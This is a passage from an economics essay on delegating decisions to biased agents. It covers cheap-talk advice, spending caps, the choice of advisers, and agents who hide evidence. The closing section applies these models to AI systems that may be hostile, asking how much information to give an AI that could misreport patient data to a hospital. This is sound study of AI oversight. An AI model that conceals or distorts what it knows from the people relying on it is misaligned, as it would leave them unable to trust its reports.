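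When k is 0.6, the agent refuses every bet that costs more than 0.4, so the principal would do better deciding for herself at prices between 0.4 and 0.5. If she knows how often each price comes up, she can go back to comparing expected payoffs to decide whether to delegate every bet. If all prices from 0 to 1 are equally likely, the agent is worth 0.16 per bet to her, compared with 0.125 if she decides for herself.

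## Does it matter whether the agent decides, advises or chooses within limits?

A principal can limit an agent's authority even over a single decision. A board that doubts a manager's values can ask for his advice and then decide for itself, or let him decide within limits. The arrangement affects how much the decision draws on his knowledge and how much his bias harms the board. The board may therefore prefer one manager as a decision-maker and another as an adviser.

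Suppose again that the board has a manager with a constant bias of b, and that the project needs t million pounds, with t equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager knows t, and each side's loss again grows with the square of the difference between the actual budget and the one it wants.

If the board decides alone, it should set the budget at 0.5, and its expected loss is the variance of t, 1/12 (about 0.083). If it lets the manager choose freely, its loss is b², so full delegation is better when b is below √(1/12), or about 0.289.

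### Why biased advice is vague

The manager may instead only advise the board. His advice is cheap talk if he loses nothing by giving it, the board can't verify it, and it doesn't bind the board.

The manager can't simply tell the board what t is. If the board believed his figure, he would add b to it. If the board then subtracted b, he would add 2b, and so on, so the board couldn't take any exact figure at face value. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, show what he can still convey in equilibrium, when neither side could gain by changing its behaviour alone. In effect, he reports only which of several intervals the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and corrected them. The theorem itself stands.)

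For example, suppose the manager's bias is 0.1. He says "low" if the project needs less than 0.3 and "high" if it needs more. The board then sets the budget at the middle of the interval he reports, either 0.15 or 0.65. When the project needs exactly 0.3, the manager wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two budgets, so he doesn't mind which he gets. He prefers 0.15 when the project needs less and 0.65 when it needs more, so he has no reason to lie.

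The same indifference has to hold at every boundary between two intervals. It implies that each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N intervals, the lengths add up to 1 only if the lowest has length

1/N − 2b(N − 1).

Each interval must have a positive length, so the manager's bias, b, limits the number of intervals he can distinguish in his advice. He can distinguish two if b is below 1/4, three if it is below 1/12, and four if it is below 1/24. If b is 1/4 or more, his advice conveys no useful information.

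Within an interval of length L, the board's average loss is L²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability L. Adding up L³/12 over the intervals gives

loss from advice = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

With a bias of 0.1 and two intervals, this is 0.0208 + 0.01, or about 0.031. (Less informative equilibria also exist, including one in which the board ignores everything the manager says. The figures here assume the most informative one, which both sides would choose before they knew the state.)

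### Deciding against advising

The formula shows that the board should prefer to delegate whenever the manager's advice would be informative. With two or more intervals, N² − 1 is at least 3, so the second term is at least b². The first term is always positive, so the board's loss from relying on advice is greater than b², its loss from letting him decide.

This comparison comes from Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets* (Foerster and Habermacher, 2025) confirms it for the uniform case used here. For more general distributions, the usual statement is that delegation is better if the bias is small enough compared with the principal's uncertainty. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) explains that a given bias distorts advice far more than it distorts decisions.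 With a bias of only 0.01, the manager's advice can distinguish seven intervals, and the board loses 0.0033 by relying on it, compared with 0.0001 if he decides.

The board gets this benefit only if it can commit to accepting the manager's choice. If his bias is 0.1 and he sets a budget of 0.6, the board can work out that the project needs only 0.5, and it will want to cut the budget. If he expects the cut, his choice becomes a request, and the board again gets only vague advice.

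Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically lowers the principal's expected utility, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Kleinberg and Kleinberg find that a principal can protect herself by refusing bad proposals, but their principal can see what a proposal is worth to her. This board can't, because it doesn't know t. It has to judge a proposed budget by what the proposal reveals about t, and the manager will choose his proposals with that in mind.

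Dessein also identifies cases in which the principal should hand the decision to an intermediary. Suppose the informed manager has a bias of 0.2, and a director with a bias of 0.15 knows nothing about the project. The manager's bias relative to the director is only 0.05, so he can distinguish three intervals when he advises the director, compared with two when he advises the board. If the director decides, the board loses 0.0225 from the director's bias and 0.0159 from the remaining uncertainty, a total of 0.038 (computed from the formulas above). It would lose 0.061 by taking the manager's advice itself and 0.040 by letting the manager decide. The board therefore does best to let the director decide, even though he is biased and knows no more than it does, because the manager will tell him more than he would tell the board.

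Dessein's comparison depends on certain conditions. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof point out that either advice or delegation can be better if the size or direction of the agent's bias depends on what the agent knows. They add that advice can also be better if the agent is only partly informed or the principal has information of her own. People may also lie less than the model assumes.

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tested some of this in a laboratory. A manager had to choose one of three projects, and only a worker knew which of four states applied. In three states, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the three projects paid the manager 120, 80 and 10, and the worker 10, 80 and 120. Workers almost always told the truth when their interests matched the manager's, but distorted their messages when those interests conflicted. Their advice was more informative than the equilibria without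 randomisation predicted, and managers often kept the decision. Equilibria with randomisation explained part of the difference. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few credulous managers may explain some of the remainder, because their presence gives strategic workers a reason to keep messages meaningful. A board that relied only on the uniform model might therefore give up on advice too soon, at least where its interests sometimes match the adviser's completely.

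### Deciding under a cap

The board can also let the manager choose any budget up to a cap. He then gets the budget he wants, t + b, unless it exceeds the cap. The best cap is the budget the board itself would choose if it knew only that the manager had reached the cap. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, derive this condition for a more general model. In the uniform case, the manager reaches a cap of c whenever t is at least c − b. The average of t in those states is (1 + c − b)/2, and this equals c when

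c = 1 − b.

To find the board's loss, split the states in two. When t is below 1 − 2b, the manager sets the budget he wants and the board loses b². When t is above 1 − 2b, the budget is 1 − b, which misses t by at most b in either direction. These states contribute 2b³/3 to the expected loss. The total is

b²(1 − 2b) + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3.

The cap lowers the board's loss only slightly when the bias is small, because the manager rarely reaches it. The loss falls from 0.010 to 0.0087 at a bias of 0.1, and from 0.040 to 0.029 at a bias of 0.2. At a bias of 0.5, the cap is 0.5 and the manager always reaches it, so the board loses 1/12, as it would by deciding alone. Delegating under a cap is therefore better than deciding alone for any bias below 0.5, while full delegation is better only for biases below 0.289.

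Ball and Gao credit Bengt Holmström (1977) with proving that a range of permitted decisions is the best limit in this setting. They add that Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano (1991) allowed the bias to change with the state. A range is still best unless the bias changes too sharply, in which case the principal should offer just two options. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) use a model with more general preferences in *Optimal delegation* and find that a range is best if the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's.

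The board also has to commit to the cap, because when the chosen budget is below the cap, the board would like to cut it by b. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2007) studies a principal who faces a new agent in every period and can't bind herself by contract. A patient principal has reason to keep her word, because later agents could stop trusting her if she overrules one. Alonso and Matouschek find that a cap is optimal for almost all distributions of the state when the bias is small. The right cap also depends on b, which the board may not know exactly.

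### How the arrangement changes the choice

Now suppose the board could choose a second manager who wants exactly what it wants but knows less. His information leaves a residual variance of 0.03. The board loses 0.030 with him whether he decides or advises, because he has no reason to mislead it, and the board has no reason to limit him. The table compares this with the board's loss from the informed manager, computed from the formulas above.

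| Informed manager's bias | He decides freely | He advises | He decides under the best cap | Aligned manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.054 | 0.030 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.030 |

At a bias of 0.1, the informed manager is the better choice if the board delegates the decision, with or without a cap. If the board only wants advice, the aligned manager is slightly better. At a bias of 0.2, the aligned manager is better for both advice and full delegation, but the informed manager is slightly better for delegation with a cap.

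The board should prefer the informed manager up to a bias of about 0.096 if he advises, 0.173 if he decides freely, and 0.203 if he decides under a cap. So it should be much stricter about alignment when choosing an adviser, even though an adviser has no power to act on his bias. An adviser hides part of what he knows because the board can overrule him, whereas a manager who makes the decision uses everything he knows.

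Payments between the principal and the agent can also change who decides. In Foerster and Habermacher's model, the agent can charge a fee for his services or pay the principal for the right to decide. At a bias of 0.3, the board loses 0.083 if it decides alone and 0.090 if it delegates, so without payments it would decide alone. The informed manager loses 0.173 if the board decides and nothing if he does. He can compensate the board for its extra loss of 0.007 and still gain, as long as avoiding a given loss is worth at least about 4 per cent as much money to him as to the board.

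By the same reasoning, an informed manager with a bias of 0.2 could outbid the aligned one for full authority. The board would want compensation worth at least 0.01 by its own values, and the manager would gain 0.07 from having full authority. The payment has to come from his own resources, since otherwise the board would be paying itself.

### An ally or an expert as adviser

Political leaders usually take advice and keep the decision. In the 2025 version of their paper, written with Dimitri Migrow, Park and Squintani study which advisers a leader should consult when one is closer to her politically and another is better informed. The state is again uniform between 0 and 1 and losses are squared, but nobody knows the state exactly.

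The state is like the share of red balls in an urn. The leader draws one ball, and the expert independently draws another. The ally also draws a ball, but sometimes misreads its colour. Each adviser then tells the leader which colour he saw, but he can lie. Both advisers have known biases, and the ally's is smaller.

After her own draw, the leader's expected loss is 1/18, or 0.056. If the expert also tells her truthfully what he drew, it falls to 1/24, or 0.042. Her best decision is then 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on whether they drew zero, one or two red balls. If he lied, her decision would move by 0.25. Suppose he wants it to be 0.1 higher than the truth would make it. A lie that raised it would leave it 0.15 too high for him, which is worse than the 0.1 too low he gets by telling the truth. He therefore tells the truth as long as his bias is at most 0.125, half the distance a lie would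 move her decision.

The table shows how this works out if the ally misreads one ball in five (computed from the model's conditions for truthful advice).

| Whom the leader consults | Her expected loss | Largest bias for truthful advice: ally | Largest bias for truthful advice: expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | 0.056 | – | – |
| the ally | 0.051 | 0.069 | – |
| the expert | 0.042 | – | 0.125 |
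| both | 0.039 | 0.053 | 0.117 |

The limits are lower when the leader consults both agents, because each report moves her decision less. A lie is less likely to push the decision too far, so lying is more tempting.

The leader's best choice of advisers therefore changes twice as the expert's bias grows. Suppose the ally's bias is 0.05. If the expert's bias is 0.10, both will tell the truth, and the leader should consult both. If the expert's bias is 0.12, he will tell the truth only if he is the sole adviser. The leader should then drop the ally, even though the ally's views haven't changed and the ally would have told her the truth. If the expert's bias is 0.13, he won't tell the truth even as the sole adviser, so the leader should drop him and bring back the ally.

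The leader also has to convince the expert that she isn't consulting the ally. If he suspects she is, he will expect his report to count for less and will again be tempted to lie.

The first reversal is surprising but may not matter much in practice. In this example it applies only when the expert's bias is between 0.117 and 0.125, and the leader loses less than 0.003 by consulting the expert alone instead of both advisers. Migrow, Park and Squintani find the same pattern with continuous signals, where the leader should drop an ally with a bias of 0.05 when the expert's bias passes about 0.113 and bring the ally back when it passes 0.12. If advisers can randomise between truth and lies, the leader can keep both at somewhat higher levels of expert bias, and the range in which she should rely on the expert alone shrinks further. She loses more from the second reversal, because the ally is a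 poor substitute for an honest expert.

The pattern also holds if the ally reads his ball correctly but sometimes repeats what the leader already knows. An adviser from her own circle may therefore be less useful to her, even if he is competent.

Migrow, Park and Squintani apply the model to changes of government. Barack Obama kept Robert Gates, George W. Bush's defence secretary, despite their differences over Iraq, while Jimmy Carter distrusted Washington and relied on associates from Georgia who had no experience of national politics. These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since nobody measured how biased the advisers were or whether they told the truth.

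Delegation does not have the advantage in this model that Dessein found in his. Suppose the leader told the expert what she had drawn and let him decide. Her loss would be 1/24 plus his squared bias, compared with 1/24 if he advised her truthfully. If he was too biased to tell the truth, her loss from delegating would be at least 0.057, and she would do better to decide alone. The difference from Dessein's result arises because the expert has only two possible observations to report. If his bias is small enough, he can report exactly what he observed, so letting him decide adds his squared bias to her loss and brings in no further information.

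### When she can consult both

In Migrow, Park and Squintani's model, the leader should consult both advisers if both have biases small enough for truthful advice and the second opinion is worth its cost. In the example, consulting the ally as well as the expert lowers her loss by about 0.0027, so she should add him only if the cost is less than that. The cost may be political as well as financial, and Migrow, Park and Squintani suggest that a leader weakened by scandal may be able to consult only one of the two.

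A second adviser does not always make the first less honest. Migrow, Park and Squintani conjecture that it would make the first more honest if advisers cared about their reputations, because the leader could check one report against the other. They also cite Marco Battaglini's 2002 result that biased experts can reveal everything they know if they are perfectly informed and the decision has more than one dimension.

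For example, a board may have to decide the size of a budget and how to divide it between two offices. One manager wants a larger budget but agrees with the board about the division. The other wants more for his own office but agrees about the total. The board can ask the first manager only about the division and the second only about the total. Neither has a reason to lie about the question he is asked, so the board learns everything it needs even though both advisers are biased. This works only if their biases point in different directions and each knows the answer to the question on which he is impartial.

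### Abler advisers who reveal less

Unlike in the cases so far, the expert's extra knowledge can make him less willing to share it if his bias grows as the state moves away from the status quo. Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, have in mind civil servants who dislike abrupt changes of policy. One of their examples is an ambassador who knows about corruption in the country where he serves. He suspects that the president wants the information to use against a political rival, so he keeps it to himself and risks reassignment.

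In their model, the best policy w follows a normal distribution with mean 0 (the status quo) and variance 1. The adviser sees w plus some noise, and a more competent adviser sees less noise. He wants policy to move only part of the way from the status quo to w. Unlike cheap talk, his evidence is verifiable, so he can hide it but can't falsify it. He earns a reward for disclosing it.

If the adviser discloses his evidence, the leader sets policy at her new estimate of w; otherwise she leaves it at 0. An adviser who prefers the status quo to her new policy discloses only if the reward makes up for the difference. The leader trusts the evidence more when the adviser is competent, so she changes policy further. A competent adviser therefore loses more by disclosing the same evidence, and he hides it more often.

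Suppose the adviser wants policy to move a quarter of the way to w, and the reward is worth 0.125 to him, in the same units as his squared losses. He then discloses his evidence only if it would move policy by less than 0.5. The leader's expected loss without any advice is 1, and the table shows how much each adviser would reduce it, as computed from the model.

| Adviser's noise (variance) | How often he discloses | If he disclosed everything | If he advises | If he decides |
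|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 0.17 | 0.053 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 52% | 0.50 | 0.041 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 38% | 1.00 | 0.031 | 0.44 |

The man who knows the truth is worth less to the leader as an adviser than one whose evidence is mostly noise. His potential value is six times as high, but his divergence loss is higher by more than the gain in potential value, because he hides the evidence that would change policy most.

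Denisenko and colleagues prove that the leader is best off with an adviser of limited competence if the adviser wants policy to move less than halfway to w and the reward is positive but too small. An adviser who wants policy to move at least halfway always discloses, and more competence is then always better for the leader. A large enough reward has a similar effect. For the adviser in the table, the reward would have to be about 0.9, roughly seven times the one assumed there (also computed from the model).

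The leader could also require the adviser to disclose his information. This helps her when he already has the information, and it helps most when he is competent. But if he can choose whether to gather information, Denisenko and colleagues find that a competent adviser may respond by not gathering any. They conclude that in that case she should require disclosure only from less competent advisers.

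They don't consider letting the adviser decide. The last column of the table shows that, in this example, letting him decide would be better for the leader at every level of competence, and that she should then choose the most competent adviser. He would move policy only a quarter as far as she would like, but in the right direction, and further when the evidence was stronger. This would not work with an adviser who wanted no change at all, because he would never use the power.

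The result also depends on how the adviser's values diverge from the leader's. Denisenko and colleagues note that if the bias were constant, as it was for the managers, a more competent adviser would disclose more of his evidence. Before a leader passes over an expert because he might withhold evidence, she needs to know whether he always wants a fixed amount more than she would choose or resists change in general.

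## Can an agent be better informed because its values differ?

Most of the comparisons so far took each agent's information as given. But finding evidence usually takes effort, and how much an agent learns depends on what he wants and believes. The principal would usually like him to learn more than he chooses to, because she benefits from the information and he does the work. An agent who agrees with her completely may see little reason to investigate. One who differs from her slightly may see more, and his misalignment is then part of the reason he is better informed.

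### An agent with more doubts

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) describes a president who appoints a minister to choose between two policies, only one of which is right. The president and every candidate get a payoff of 1 if the minister picks the right policy and 0 if he doesn't, but they start with different beliefs about which policy is right. Suppose the president thinks the first policy is right with probability 0.8.

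In the simplest version, the minister can find out for certain which policy is right, but the effort is equivalent to a loss of 0.3 for him. A minister who shares the president's belief expects to be right 80 per cent of the time without investigating, so he would gain only 0.2 by finding out. He doesn't investigate, and the president gets 0.8. A minister who gives the first policy a probability of 0.6 would gain 0.4, so he investigates and the president gets 1. Their disagreement doesn't hurt her, because it disappears once he knows the answer.

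In the main model, the minister chooses how reliably he will recognise each case, and his cost is proportional to the expected fall in his uncertainty. He works hardest to recognise the case he thinks more likely, so ministers with different beliefs gather different information. The table shows results for one level of cost, computed from the paper's formulas with e^(1/λ) = 5, where λ is the cost per unit of uncertainty removed.

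| Minister's initial probability for the first policy | Picks the first when it is right | Picks the second when it is right | President's chance of the right policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| no minister, president picks the first | 100% | 0% | 0.800 |
| 0.80 (agrees with her) | 99% | 21% | 0.833 |
| 0.67 | 94% | 63% | 0.875 |
| 0.50 | 83% | 83% | 0.833 |
| 0.40 | 73% | 90% | 0.764 |

The president does best with a minister who leans the same way as she does, but less strongly. Ilinov and colleagues prove that the best minister's odds are the square root of hers:

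μ* ÷ (1 − μ*) = √(μₚ ÷ (1 − μₚ)),

where μₚ is her probability for the first policy and μ* is his. Her odds are 4 to 1, so his should be 2 to 1. The formula does not depend on the cost of learning. Any minister between 0.5 and 0.8 is better for her than one who agrees with her, but if his probability is below about 0.44, she would do better to choose the policy herself.

A small disagreement helps the president because the minister bears the effort of investigating. A minister who agrees with her chooses the investigation that maximises her chance of the right policy minus his effort. Near that maximum, small changes barely affect the total, so investigating slightly more would raise her chance by almost exactly as much as it raised his effort, and she would get the benefit without the effort. If his initial probability were 0.79 instead of 0.80, he would recognise the second policy more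 often, a gain of 0.0099 for her, and the first slightly less often, a loss of 0.0026. As his doubts grow, the gain shrinks relative to the loss, until the two are equal at 0.67.

So far, the minister has differed from the president only in his beliefs, but Ilinov and colleagues prove that different values can have the same effect. A minister who shared her belief of 0.8, but got an extra 0.28 from choosing the second policy whether or not it was right, would investigate and choose exactly as the best minister in the table does (also computed from the model). His bias against the policy she favours makes him examine the alternative more closely. It also causes no divergence loss, because when he picks the second policy, she can infer that it is right with probability 0.71 and would have made the same choice with his information.

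This equivalence depends on the minister caring, apart from his bias, only about whether the policy is right. Ilinov and colleagues show that it can fail when he has other preferences.

### Forbidding the uninformed choice

Ball and Gao found another way that different values can produce better information. Suppose again that a board's manager wants to spend b more than the project needs. If he were fully informed, the board would only need to cap his spending, but in their main model he starts out knowing nothing. The harder he works, the more likely he is to learn the right budget t (again uniform between 0 and 1). If he fails, he learns nothing, and the board can't tell whether he failed.

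A manager who has learned nothing would like to set the budget at 0.5 + b. The board can give him a reason to learn by forbidding budgets around that figure, because if he learns nothing, he must choose a budget he considers too low or too high. Ball and Gao prove that when the bias is small enough, the best list of permitted budgets has this gap and a cap. The cap is higher than it would be if the manager were already fully informed, because the freedom to choose a high budget when the project needs one is part of his reward for learning.

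Szalay showed in 2005 that a gap in the permitted budgets can motivate an unbiased manager to gather information too. But without information, an unbiased manager and the board both prefer a budget of 0.5. If the gap extends a distance g on either side of 0.5, a manager who fails to learn anything sets the budget at 0.5 − g, which adds g² to both the manager's loss and the board's.

With a biased manager, the gap is centred on 0.5 + b. If he fails, he is indifferent between its two ends, and Ball and Gao assume he takes the lower one, 0.5 + b − g. This still adds g² to his loss, so he has the same reason to work. It adds only (g − b)² to the board's loss, because the budget is closer to the 0.5 the board would have chosen. The bias therefore lowers the board's loss by 2gb − b² when the manager fails and raises it by about b² when he succeeds. If b is small compared with g, the reduction is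 much larger than the increase.

The total gain is modest, though. In a case close to the one where bias helps most, the best bias is about 0.036. The board should then forbid budgets between about 0.42 and 0.65 and above 0.99 (recomputed from the model). The manager learns t 70 per cent of the time, and the board's expected loss is 0.0287. An unbiased manager would learn t 65 per cent of the time, and the expected loss would be 0.0294, so the bias reduces the loss by a little over 2 per cent. For the cost function used here, the best bias is never more than about 0.045. Ball and Gao's proof that a small bias helps also requires learning to be easy enough that an unbiased manager with a free choice of budget would succeed at least 63 per cent of the time.

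The board must also keep its word. If the manager sets the budget at 0.42, the board may suspect that he has failed and want to raise the budget to 0.5. A manager who expected the board to do so would have less reason to work.

### Evidence gathered to persuade

An adviser may also work harder because he thinks the principal is wrong. In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) study an adviser who wants the same decision as the principal in every state but has a different opinion about which state is likely. The principal expects the state to be 0 on average, and the adviser expects it to be μ. With enough effort, he may find evidence, which he can hide but not falsify. Losses again grow with the square of the error.

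Suppose first that everyone sees what he finds. Let both parties' uncertainty about the state have a variance of 1, and let the evidence have an error variance of 1, so that each of them moves halfway towards it. Without evidence, she chooses 0, which he expects to be wrong by μ. With evidence, he expects to disagree with her decision by only μ/2. The evidence is therefore worth

0.5 + μ² − (μ/2)² = 0.5 + 0.75μ²

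to him. The 0.5 comes from knowing more about the state, and the rest comes from persuading her. An adviser with μ = 1 gains 1.25 from finding evidence, compared with 0.5 for a like-minded adviser, so he will work harder to find it.

If only the adviser sees what he finds, he will hide some of the evidence that would move the decision maker away from his opinion. She allows for this, so when he reports nothing, she moves her decision against him. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect. It gives him another reason to look for evidence, but she doesn't learn what he hides. If advisers' efforts were fixed, she would do best with a like-minded adviser. Che and Kartik prove that when advisers choose their own effort, some difference of opinion is better than none. For a small difference, the harm from concealment is negligible compared with the benefit of the extra effort he makes to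 persuade her.

This argument does not apply to a small difference in values. Suppose the adviser shares the principal's opinion but always wants the decision to be b higher than she does. He doesn't expect evidence to bring her decision closer to his on average. If everyone sees the evidence, his bias gives him no extra reason to look for it. If only he sees it, he does have an extra reason, because she will suspect him of hiding evidence if he shows her none. But for a small bias, the harm from concealment is about as large as the benefit of the extra search. In one numerical example, a small bias makes the principal worse off, and she prefers a biased adviser to a like-minded one only when b exceeds about 1.4, twice the standard deviation of her own uncertainty.

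Different values can still help when combined with a different opinion. Suppose the adviser with μ = 1 also prefers a decision 0.5 lower than hers in every state. After seeing any evidence, he now wants the same decision as she does, so he has no reason to hide it. Finding evidence is still worth 0.75 to him, 50% more than to a like-minded adviser (computed from the model).

The principal gets these benefits only if she keeps the decision. If the adviser could decide, he would choose μ when he had no evidence. Finding evidence would then be worth only 0.5 to him, because he would have nobody to persuade. Dessein's case for delegating to a biased manager assumed that the manager already knew the state. In the president's example, by contrast, the result is the same whether the minister decides or advises, provided the president expects his advice to be informative and follows it.

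Ilinov and colleagues doubt that the persuasion argument would hold if the adviser could choose what kind of evidence to look for, because he might then look for more persuasive evidence instead of more evidence. Che and Kartik report that majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more judges dissent, which fits their argument. But hard cases could produce both long opinions and dissent, and a long opinion may show only that the judges put more work into writing it.

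### The right to stop an investigation

If an agent might investigate for too long or in the wrong places, the principal may want the right to stop him and decide for herself. In *Delegation of Learning from Multiple Sources of Information*, Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2025) find that this right can make her worse off, even if she sees everything he learns.

Suppose an adviser investigates a fund for an investor. They agree that she should buy it if it is good and reject it if it is bad, but he benefits more from a purchase than she does and less from a rejection. He can look for proof that the fund is good or proof that it is bad, and time spent on one leaves less for the other. The only downside of looking is that it delays the decision.

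If delay is moderately costly, the adviser looks for evidence that could change his mind. When he thinks the fund is probably bad, he looks for proof that it is good. The longer he finds none, the worse the fund looks, until he rejects it. The investor is more willing to reject the fund, so she would like to stop him sooner. If she has the right to do so, she avoids the extra delay.

But the adviser will anticipate this. If she is going to interrupt and reject the fund, he gains less from looking for proof that it is good, so for some middling beliefs he will look for proof that it is bad instead. If he finds none, the fund will look better and better, and he will eventually buy it. At those beliefs, the investor would have preferred him to look for proof that it was good.

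Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova prove that when the two are closely aligned, the right to stop helps her if she starts out fairly sure that the fund is bad, but harms her for some less extreme starting beliefs. When they are less closely aligned, it never harms her. She then wants to reject the fund at beliefs where he would still be looking for proof that it was bad, and he can't avoid the interruption by changing what he looks for.

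Xu's guarantee for a principal who keeps the option to decide doesn't protect the investor here, because in Xu's model that option has no effect on what the agent learns. If the adviser also had to pay for the investigation, he might want to stop before she wanted him to, and her right to stop him would then make no difference.

### Small differences and equal ability

These models show that the ally principle can fail even among equally able agents. Che and Kartik assume that finding evidence is equally hard for all advisers, and the like-minded one may still be the worse choice because he puts less effort into looking. The principal should therefore compare what the agents will know when they decide, not only what they could find out.

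A modest difference in ability can outweigh this effect. In the president's example, the best minister raises her chance of the right policy from 0.833 to 0.875. A minister who agreed with her would do equally well if learning took him 17 per cent less effort. If learning took everyone about two thirds less effort, the minister who agreed with her would give her a chance of 0.990 and the best one 0.992 (both comparisons computed from the model). A bias that encourages an agent to look for information adds little if he already has it or can get it with almost no effort.

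The gain also depends on the principal not having to pay for the extra effort. If the president had to compensate the minister for his full cost, the best minister among those with her beliefs would be one who also shared her values, because he would already weigh that cost against her chance of getting the right policy. Che and Kartik consider a milder case, in which the principal has to pay the adviser enough to accept the job. Some difference of opinion is still worth having if, for example, the principal cares more about the decision, relative to money, than the adviser does.

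Large differences help only in special cases. Che and Kartik describe a jury model by Gerardi and Yariv in which the most useful juror typically has an extreme bias opposite to the decision maker's. This juror expects a verdict he dislikes, and with only two possible verdicts, he has reason to look for evidence because it can't make the result worse for him. If many decisions are possible, evidence can move the result further from what he wants, so he no longer has this reason to look for it.

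### When the gain comes from commitment

An agent with different values can also help the principal by changing what other people expect. Ball and Gao mention Kenneth Rogoff's 1985 argument for appointing a central banker who puts extra weight on stabilising inflation. A government may promise low inflation but later be tempted to allow more for a temporary rise in employment. Firms and workers who foresee this will raise prices and wages in advance. If the government hands the decision to someone known to dislike inflation more than it does, firms and workers have less reason to raise them.

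The banker doesn't need to know anything that the government doesn't. The government benefits because other people know who will decide and because it can't take the decision back. Similarly, someone who would sell her house for 300,000 pounds might leave the negotiation to a stubborn brother who would refuse anything below 320,000. A buyer who knows this may offer 320,000, even if the brother knows nothing about house prices. But the seller risks losing a buyer who would have paid at most 310,000.

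The board in Ball and Gao's model also has to commit itself, but its commitment helps by making the manager learn more. To tell the two kinds of gain apart, the principal can ask whether she would still benefit if outsiders didn't know who was deciding. The president would still benefit because her minister would investigate just as much, but the seller would not, and she would have no reason to ask her brother what the house is worth.

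## What if the principal does not know how aligned the agent is?

So far, the principal has mostly known what the agent wanted. The board could set the right cap because it knew its manager's bias, and the president could pick the best minister because she knew every candidate's opinions. More often, a principal has to guess an agent's values from his past decisions, what he says about himself and who pays him. She can then list the biases he might have, give each a probability, and calculate her expected loss.

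### Unbiased on average

Suppose again that a manager knows a project needs t million pounds and is free to spend t + b. The board loses b². If it doesn't know b, it expects to lose the average of b², which equals

(average bias)² + variance of the bias.

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies this formula to AI systems whose preferences their users can't observe. A manager who is equally likely to want 4 million too much or 4 million too little is unbiased on average, but the board's loss with him is 16, compared with 9 for a manager who always wants 3 million too much.

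Uncertainty about an agent's competence hurts the principal less than uncertainty about his alignment. If a manager's residual variance is equally likely to be 4 or 16, the board's expected loss is the same as if the variance were certainly 10. But if his bias is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the expected loss is 13, compared with 9 for a certain bias of 3. Even so, a leader shouldn't always prefer proven loyalty to proven ability. *Choosing Political Advisers* compares a competent adviser of uncertain loyalty with a loyal adviser of unknown competence, and reports conditions under which a leader should delegate to the least loyal adviser.

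*Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long, 2019) studies voters who can decide a policy themselves, without knowing the state of the world, or leave it to a politician who knows the state but whose views they don't know. The state is equally likely to be anywhere within ε of its average, and the politician's bias anywhere within τ of zero. The median voter is better off with the politician only if τ is smaller than ε. So an elected expert with no bias on average can still be worse than an uninformed vote. If the average bias is μ instead of zero, the politician is the better choice only if 3μ² is less than ε² − τ².

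Averages can be misleading in the first box example too. Bob's constant is either +4 or −3, which averages 0.5. Alice would have lost nothing if the constant had been exactly 0.5, but she lost 5/12.

Learning the manager's bias can therefore reduce the board's loss a lot. Suppose t is uniform between 0 and 1, and the manager's bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.4. The board loses 0.080 on average if it lets him decide and 0.083 if it decides alone, so delegating is slightly better. If it could learn his bias first, it would delegate only if he were unbiased, and its average loss would fall to 0.042.

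### A small chance of disaster

Now suppose an agent is almost certainly benign. If he is, delegating gains the principal 10 compared with deciding herself. If he isn't, she loses 1,000. With a probability p that he isn't benign, delegating is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 1,000 × p = 10 − 1,010p,

which is positive only if p is below 10/1,010, or about 1 per cent.

Small errors in p matter more than large errors in the other numbers. If the principal thinks p is 0.5 per cent, she expects to gain 4.95. If it is really 2 per cent, she should expect to lose 10.20. Overestimating the benign agent's gain by a fifth throws off her expected gain by only about 2, as does an error of 0.2 percentage points in p. Even if she carefully studies how much better the agent forecasts, or how many more options he has, she still won't know whether to choose him if she can't tell a chance of 0.5 per cent from one of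 2 per cent.

She also has to average over the values p might have, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is, rather than rely on her best guess. Suppose she thinks p is probably 0.1 per cent, but gives a 10 per cent chance that she has misjudged the agent and p is really 10 per cent. Her overall probability is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.09 per cent. That is above the limit of 1 per cent, so she shouldn't delegate, even though her best guess is a tenth of the limit.

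She can avoid these estimates by using a worst-case rule, which means choosing whichever option has the better worst outcome. If she can be sure of 0 by deciding herself, she never delegates under this rule, even if the chance of disaster is one in a billion and the gain is 900. But if deciding herself could lead to a loss of 2,000, she would delegate however likely the agent was to be hostile. She also still needs to judge which outcomes are possible at all, because adding a one-in-a-billion disaster to the list can reverse her decision, even though it would change almost nothing under an expected-value rule.

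### What to show an AI that may be hostile

In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) combine the two rules. They ask how much information a principal should give an AI that may be perfectly aligned with her or completely opposed to her.

Suppose a hospital must decide which patients should have a risky treatment. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. The hospital knows from its records that 40 per cent of patients need the treatment, but not which ones. It can show the AI further attributes, such as when each patient's irregular heartbeats occur. The hospital knows how common each attribute is but not how that attribute relates to the need for treatment. The AI reports that relation, and the hospital treats every group in which at least half the patients need treatment according to the report.

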